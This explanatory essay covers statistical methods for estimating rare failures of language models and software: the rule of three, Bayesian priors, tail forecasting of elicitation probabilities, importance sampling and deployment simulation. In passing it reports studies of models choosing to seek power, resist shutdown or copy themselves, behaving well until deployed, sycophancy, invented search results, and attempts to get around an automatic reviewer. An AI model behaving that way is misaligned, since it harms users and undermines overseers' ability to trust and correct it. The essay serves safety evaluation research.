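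Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered almost the distance required in the easiest case. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million miles without a driver. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies roughly 185 such crashes where about 1,025 would be expected, a difference far too large to be luck. The same mileage is barely enough to judge deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the RAND standard. Waymo's mileage also comes from cars already on the road, so no regulator could have asked for it before release.

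### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had met this problem by the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

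Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the critical systems on board. They allow that software might be this reliable, but argue that nobody could know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

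Both papers examine shortcuts and find none that works. One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running.

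Redundancy can make failures rarer, but perhaps by less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. If three separately written programs vote on each output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, this happens about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report that when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. A developer who puts a safety filter on a language model and multiplies the two failure rates may similarly underestimate the risk, since an odd phrasing that gets past the model may well get past the filter.

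Part of this argument does not apply to language models, because developers can run many copies at once and need not wait for a real flight to end. A company that already answers billions of prompts a day has the computers to generate 3 billion test answers, though not cheaply. Checking the answers is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their paper after 20 years and wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the main doubts were now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of recognising a failure. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and how much they can spend, and that some readers had wrongly thought they had set a fixed numerical limit.

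### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound depends on four assumptions that are not quite true of a chatbot: the tests are independent, the test inputs resemble real ones, the detector catches every failure, and the product stays the same after testing.

A developer who asks 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 answers but far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that put each prompt to each model three times. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. A small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. When failures are this concentrated, the number of different prompts matters much more than the number of answers. In the extreme case where a prompt either always fails or never does, 100 clean prompts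 support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, however often the developer repeats them. An individual prompt with three clean answers could still fail 63% of the time, as solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 shows.

Fresh random conversations from real use would largely solve this problem. Without them, statisticians can model the dependence directly. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a separate probability of failure for runs that follow a failure, and ask the assessor to state how confident they are that failures cluster. This is more honest than assuming independence, but the assessor must also justify that confidence.

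Unrepresentative inputs are a more serious problem, because a larger sample does not help. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test, such as very long ones or ones in a language the testers do not speak, and that the model fails in one in a thousand of these. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, or 10,000 failures a day at a billion conversations. The model could pass 3 billion tests drawn from the other 99% and still have this failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Some users also search for prompts that make a chatbot fail. When they share one, the failure rate rises even though the model has not changed.

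The effect of an imperfect detector is easier to calculate. If the detector catches a fraction s of failures, the chance that a test shows a visible failure is sp instead of p. The equation becomes (1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound rises to about 3/(sn). A detector that misses half of all failures has s = 0.5, which doubles the bound to 6/n:

| Share of failures the detector catches | Bound after 10,000 clean tests | Possible failures a day, at a billion conversations | Clean tests needed to limit failures to one a day |
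| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| Half | 6 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 6 billion |
| One in ten | 30 in 10,000 | 3 million | 30 billion |
| None | No bound | No bound | No number is enough |

A factor of two is tolerable if the developer knows about it, but s is hard to measure. The obvious method is to plant known failures among the test conversations and count how many the detector finds. Even if it finds all 20 planted failures, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the exact form of the rule of three, and that bound applies only to failures like the planted ones. The last row of the table applies to unforeseen harms, which need open-ended audits, and to delayed harms, for which trials with people are more suitable.

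False alarms also matter at this scale. If a detector wrongly flags one clean conversation in 10,000, a test of 3 billion conversations will produce about 300,000 false alarms for people to sort through. Testers may be tempted to record less detail to reduce this work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the effect of missing detail on assessments of a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that a log that records only that the monitor failed, without saying how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. They assume the labels in the log are correct, so their model leaves out mistaken judgements about what counts as a failure.

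Finally, a test is evidence about the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests supporting a reliability claim must all use the same software version, and that each new version of a self-driving car needs some road testing. On a strict reading, a chatbot developer would have to restart its testing from zero with every update. That would waste what was learned from the previous version, but it would be reckless to assume that an update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a system.

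### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. Newer methods for language models can need fewer tests because they also measure how likely each query was to produce a failure. An older approach, from reliability engineering, uses what testers usually know about a system before they start. They may have a record from similar earlier products or understand how part of the system works, and this knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed.

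Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine test results with what the assessor knew beforehand. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. They multiply each probability by the chance that the failure rate would have produced the observed test results, then rescale the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, the assessor's probabilities after the test. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, a 95% posterior probability for a claim means that the assessor thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true.

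Choosing the prior is difficult. Zhao and colleagues point out that few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and that any convenient curve adds assumptions they do not hold. The conclusion is very sensitive to the curve when the data contain no failures, though the choice would hardly matter if they contained many. They therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our engineering goal." The method then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among those that fit this statement.

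For a clean test record, this worst case is simple. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the engineering goal and p for the less strict limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a failure rate just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is

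θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND problem, with a goal of making cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. They find that a developer with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, and one with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The other figures in this table use the same formula, and the chatbot's goal is also a hundred times stricter than the claim.

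| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death to match human drivers | Clean conversations to show at most one failure in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 750 million |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim needs almost exactly as many tests as under the rule of three, and a more sceptical one needs more. An assessor who starts at 95% needs none, because they already believe the claim as strongly as the standard requires. The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as the prior, and a developer who wants to release a model has an obvious motive to choose a high one.

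Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. A tester wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester can reach that conclusion only by already believing, before the test, that the chance was close to 50%, because a thousand hours without failure would barely change the estimate.

To justify the 90% figure for cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on separate safety systems that do something simple, such as stopping the vehicle. Engineers can check these systems by conventional methods and look at how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of faults. Successful simulations would add some confidence. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can prove the design of the machine-learned parts correct. This is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot, because almost all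 of it is machine-learned, often including the filter meant to catch its mistakes.

A developer might instead appeal to its record with earlier models. If an assessor starts out not knowing how often a development method succeeds, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as Littlewood and Strigini explain. After ten successful models, this is 11/12, or about 92%. But in the chatbot example, a model succeeds only if it meets the goal of one failure in 100 billion conversations. By the rule of three, showing that even one earlier model met this goal would take 300 billion conversations without a failure, or 300 days at a billion a day, with a detector that missed nothing. The new model would also have to be similar to the old ones in relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. Developers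 release new frontier models largely because they can do things that earlier ones could not, so the argument is weakest for these new abilities, which cause the most concern.

Zhao and colleagues find two further limits to prior evidence. First, however many tests a system passes, the assessor can never support a claim stricter than the original goal, because the prior gives no reason to believe one. Second, prior evidence no longer reduces the amount of testing needed once a failure occurs. After a single death, showing that cars kill at most 0.41 people per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles of driving by the conservative method, compared with 1.15 billion by a Bayesian method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

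The method is probably most useful for updates. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim, and the company then changes its software. The new version needs no road tests if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than double what the original car needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the original benefited from 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, whereas the new version has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer could reuse old evidence for a small, well-understood change but would need extensive new tests for a retrained model.

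Staged release extends the same reasoning to real use. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. Kalra and Paddock also favour pilot studies, with rules designed to change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other evidence, a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for as long again. A chatbot developer that began with 10,000 clean tests and doubled the total at every stage would pass 3 billion conversations after 19 doublings. But each doubling would carry a 50% chance of the first failure, which after release would affect a user.

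## Experiments on forecasting rare model behaviour from small samples

A language model offers a tester more information than the passes and failures used in the rule of three, because it calculates probabilities for its possible outputs. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and choosing partly at random according to those probabilities. The same question may therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that asking it once makes the model show a given behaviour. Suppose two queries both get safe answers in a test, but one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other of one in a trillion. A tester who only counts failures would treat them alike, though the first is far more dangerous.

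A tester can measure an elicitation probability by asking the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. For one exact answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in ten billion. Calculating this takes a single run of the model, even if the model has never given that answer.

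### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast risk at a scale that nobody has tested. They assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later, real ones. The tester measures each query's elicitation probability p and converts it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line:

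ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to this score, and so multiplies −ln p by the same fraction each time.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. Reducing it by another quarter for each further factor of ten gives the rest of the table.

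| Rank of the query | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 18.4 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10.4 | −2.34 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 7.8 | −2.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Top 1 in a billion (forecast) | 2.5 | −0.90 | 0.09 |

The riskiest query in the test would produce the behaviour about once in a million attempts, so an ordinary test would find nothing. But the riskiest query in a billion is forecast to produce it in 9% of attempts. This forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the top 1 in 1,000 queries had a measured probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would have been about nine times lower.

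The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel family, but elicitation scores are not guaranteed to belong to it. Jones and colleagues compare the pattern to the regular way language models improve with more training, but the main argument for the line is that it often fits.

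They forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries, each asked once, produces the behaviour. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

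### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out one key fact. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that the model under test would answer each query with a fixed sentence containing that fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

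As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The many harmless queries therefore determine the shape of the tail. The table converts the researchers' average errors from powers of ten into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

| What the forecast predicted | Straight line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
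| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 50 | 230 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model it should hold back.

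The typical error was a factor of 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer who made one forecast for one substance would not know whether it was among that 28%. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the typical error by a factor of almost five.

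The misaligned choices in the table came from a test with ordinary rather than hostile instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. The model under test then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The small errors for worst-query risk are less impressive than they look, because many of these probabilities were probably already close to one. When no test prompt had raised the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option above 50%, forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real work and real tools.

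The fixed sentence is another simplification, because a model can reveal the same fact in many ways. A smaller experiment therefore put 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times each and searched every answer for a keyword. Forecasts of how often the worst deployment query would produce the keyword were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. When the worst query stayed below 50% in the test but the worst in deployment exceeded it, the forecast predicted this three times out of four. This is the paper's most realistic result, but it required about a million answers and covered at most 10,000 deployment queries.

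None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend smoothly, since a billion is only somewhat further along the line on a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but no experiment has tested this, and any bend in the line would cause a larger error the further the tester extended it.

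### When real queries differ from the test

In the main experiment, one model wrote all the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than real users' queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the same forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

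In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, 250 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This is worrying because the second set was only about eight times as large as the first, while the method is meant to extrapolate from thousands of queries to billions.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the top scores, combined with the usual way of assigning each score a rarity, tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the tail curves instead of being straight, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. And if deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast will be too low. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a kind that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a billion real queries would include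 about 20,000. The other queries may still fit a straight line perfectly, so a good fit does not rule out such failures.

A better forecasting method could not solve that last problem from the same data, so they propose changing the model. During training they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and adjust the model so that forecasts from the test to the deployment are more accurate. The training blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler form of training, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3.

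A regulator might reasonably prefer a model that has been trained to make its failures predictable. However, this method requires the training set to already contain the rare kinds of query. A developer who has never collected long conversations in Yoruba, for example, could not use it to make failures in them predictable.

### Estimating one query's risk by importance sampling

Forecasts across queries require a good estimate for each query in the test. Repeating each query many times is the most direct way to get one, and it can change how safe a model looks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. The requests contained none of the tricks that people use to get around safeguards. They first took a single answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely token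 at every step. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model judge them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten percentage points in the second. A buyer who compared them on a standard benchmark would miss this difference.

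The second column needs some caution because judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers if the errors were spread evenly. But the judge might wrongly flag another model's safe answers more often. The harms also vary in severity. One of the milder requests asked for help posting fake reviews of a rival bar.

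Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Write p(x) for the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) for the altered model's. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate of the query's risk is

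(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each harmful answer x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model, so it counts for less the more the alteration favoured it. The average value of one term is the sum over all answers of q(x) × h(x) p(x)/q(x), where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) h(x), which is the original model's probability of a harmful answer. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, provided the altered model has some chance of producing every harmful answer that the original could produce.

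Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model does so half the time, making each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original model is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful answer.

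The results were close to this ideal. Using 500 to 1,000 answers, Angell and colleagues generally matched the estimates they had obtained from 10,000, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. They found similar reductions for sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The method helped most when the behaviour was rare. Their smallest estimates are harder to trust because 10,000 answers are too few to confirm them. For example, they put the chance that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully at 5 in a trillion.

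#### The earlier version of the problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already set out the general problem, which they called low probability estimation. Using very small models of one, two and four layers, they made the input random instead of the output, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token when given a random string of tokens. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

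Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Activation extrapolation was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. It fits a distribution to values computed inside the model and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the weaker method because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, and sometimes nobody can. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate because the outputs behave as if they were random. Similarly, a model might behave well until it sees convincing evidence that it has been deployed. If testers can't produce that evidence, they need a method that can estimate the risk without it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper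 Evaluation* (2026) continues this line of work by looking for rare events among a model's internal states instead of its inputs.

### How much the wording matters

Even an exact estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, without trying to bypass safeguards. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

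They checked this with ordinary sampling on 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of these requests when each was tried 100 times in its original wording, and to 61% when the worst paraphrase of each was used. A benchmark with one version of each question therefore measures the wording almost as much as the topic. A developer with a fixed budget would probably learn more from a modest number of samples for each of many wordings than from a very precise estimate for one.

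Risk estimates for many wordings can be used to forecast the risks of new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because they split the paraphrases at random. Almost every request would have had paraphrases on both sides of the split, so the forecast was not tested on new subjects.

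### Estimates that are right only on average

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong most of the time. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, and the second accounts for 99% of its failures. The altered model produces the first kind often but the second only once in 100,000 answers. A tester who draws 1,000 answers will miss the second kind 99% of the time and get an estimate 100 times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single example with a huge weight will make the estimate about 100 times too high, which brings the average across all cases to the correct value.

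Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem in practice. They studied how often an 8-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code after training meant to prevent it. On short expressions, where there was only one way to fail, estimates from importance sampling in the style of Angell and colleagues were typically within 20% of a direct count. On longer pieces of code, the method sometimes failed completely. For one task, the altered model never produced any of the insecure programs that appeared in the direct count, and the estimate was too low by a factor of about 60. Only the compute-intensive direct count showed which programs were missing, so a tester relying on the estimate alone would have had no warning.

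Their own method combines sampling with extrapolation. They use the difference between the model before and after safety training to define a series of versions in which the failure becomes steadily more common. They measure the failure rate in one version where it is common, use the token probabilities to calculate how fast the rate is changing there, and extend that trend back to the real model. With about 1,000 graded answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the task where the importance sampling estimate was 60 times too low, this method's estimate was 31% too high. The method depends on the trend staying straight, and its worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

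Yang, Mittal and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the altered model is counted. It also needs no initial examples of the failure. However, the two models they used were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They also chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens, which are very different from failures such as an agent deleting a company's database.

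In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) produce rare texts by making a long series of small changes. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with probabilities below about one in 100,000 and found no examples, because small changes rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated type of failure.

All of this is harder for long answers. The weight p(x)/q(x) for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the two models differed by 1% on every token, always in the same direction, the ratio would be 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Yang and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty, and it is worst for agents, which may write many thousands of tokens per task. Angell and colleagues experimented only with single questions to models that do not reason before answering.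 They outline how to include a chain of reasoning or a simulated user, but did not test either. Today's leading models reason at length and work as agents, so the best evidence for these methods comes from a type of use that is now less important.

### Users who adapt and harms without a name

The forecasts treat queries as independent draws from a fixed source, but a determined attacker keeps varying any wording that nearly works. In the paraphrasing experiment, choosing the most effective of only 25 innocent rewordings raised some risks from negligible to likely, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter.

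A developer could respond by forecasting what an attacker would achieve. Jones and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a tester used forecasts to choose whether many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the more dangerous query. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. They were correct 79% of the time when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100. This is useful for planning red-teaming, but the attackers in the experiment did not learn from their failures.

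The methods also require someone to define failure before the test. Jones and colleagues used a sentence or a keyword, and Angell and colleagues used a judge with written instructions. OpenAI could have estimated the elicitation probability of sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update, but only if it had decided to test for it.

Testers can keep their samples in a form that lets them check for harms identified later. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw answers only from the original model. They pause partway through a batch, make extra copies of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total probability stays the same and the estimate remains unbiased.

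They then tested what happens when the definition of harm changes. They first estimated the probability that a small model that writes children's stories would produce a very toxic one, then lowered the threshold to include milder toxicity. Using the original samples, the method of Angell and colleagues had an error of 3% at the first threshold but gave an estimate 58% too low at the second, because the altered model had produced mostly the most toxic stories. The best versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. A company that stored such samples could reuse them when a new concern arose. Someone would still have to raise the concern, though, and including milder toxicity changes the definition much less than adding a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

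### Who can run these tests

Most of these methods require access that outsiders do not have. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires versions of the model from before and after safety training, with the full token probabilities of both. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial chatbot has to estimate risk by counting failures among its answers. With 100 answers per query, a tester cannot distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100 million, because both will nearly always show zero failures. The tester may then not have the ten highest scores needed for the straight-line forecast.

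According to Reichherzer and colleagues, even developers still mostly count failures. They point to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, which reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a billion, or whether the latest round of safety training reduced it. OpenAI has the access needed to make a better estimate.

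CAISI is in a better position than most outsiders to use importance sampling, because developers give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. These might serve as the altered models if developers also let CAISI read the token probabilities of both those versions and the originals.

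## Simulated deployment: replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Users' recent conversations with a popular chatbot provide better test questions than testers could write. In a deployment simulation, the company that runs the chatbot replays these conversations with an unreleased model to predict how that model will behave after release. Unlike forecasts for a single rare behaviour, a search through the simulated replies can also find misbehaviour that nobody had defined. The company can later compare its predictions with the replies users received.

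OpenAI ran the most complete trial of the method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues applied it to four releases in the GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It deletes everything after each chosen message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour the developer does not already track, and the developer starts tracking any important ones.

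Next, the developer freezes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. A grader is a set of instructions that another model follows to decide whether a reply counts as that misbehaviour. If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The grader is frozen because a developer who could adjust it after release could make the measured rate match almost any forecast.

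Ordinary safety tests can't directly predict how often a model will fail real users, because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts. A model that fails on 20% of those prompts might fail one real user in a thousand or one in a million.

Each simulation covers a single reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and the user never responds to the new model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated more turns, but their graders looked for misbehaviour visible in one reply. The method cannot show how someone would change over several months of talking to the new model. It also provides no user reactions to the new model's replies, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using such reactions to find unknown failures.

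### Predicted and observed rates

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers or people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

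The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final predictions on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

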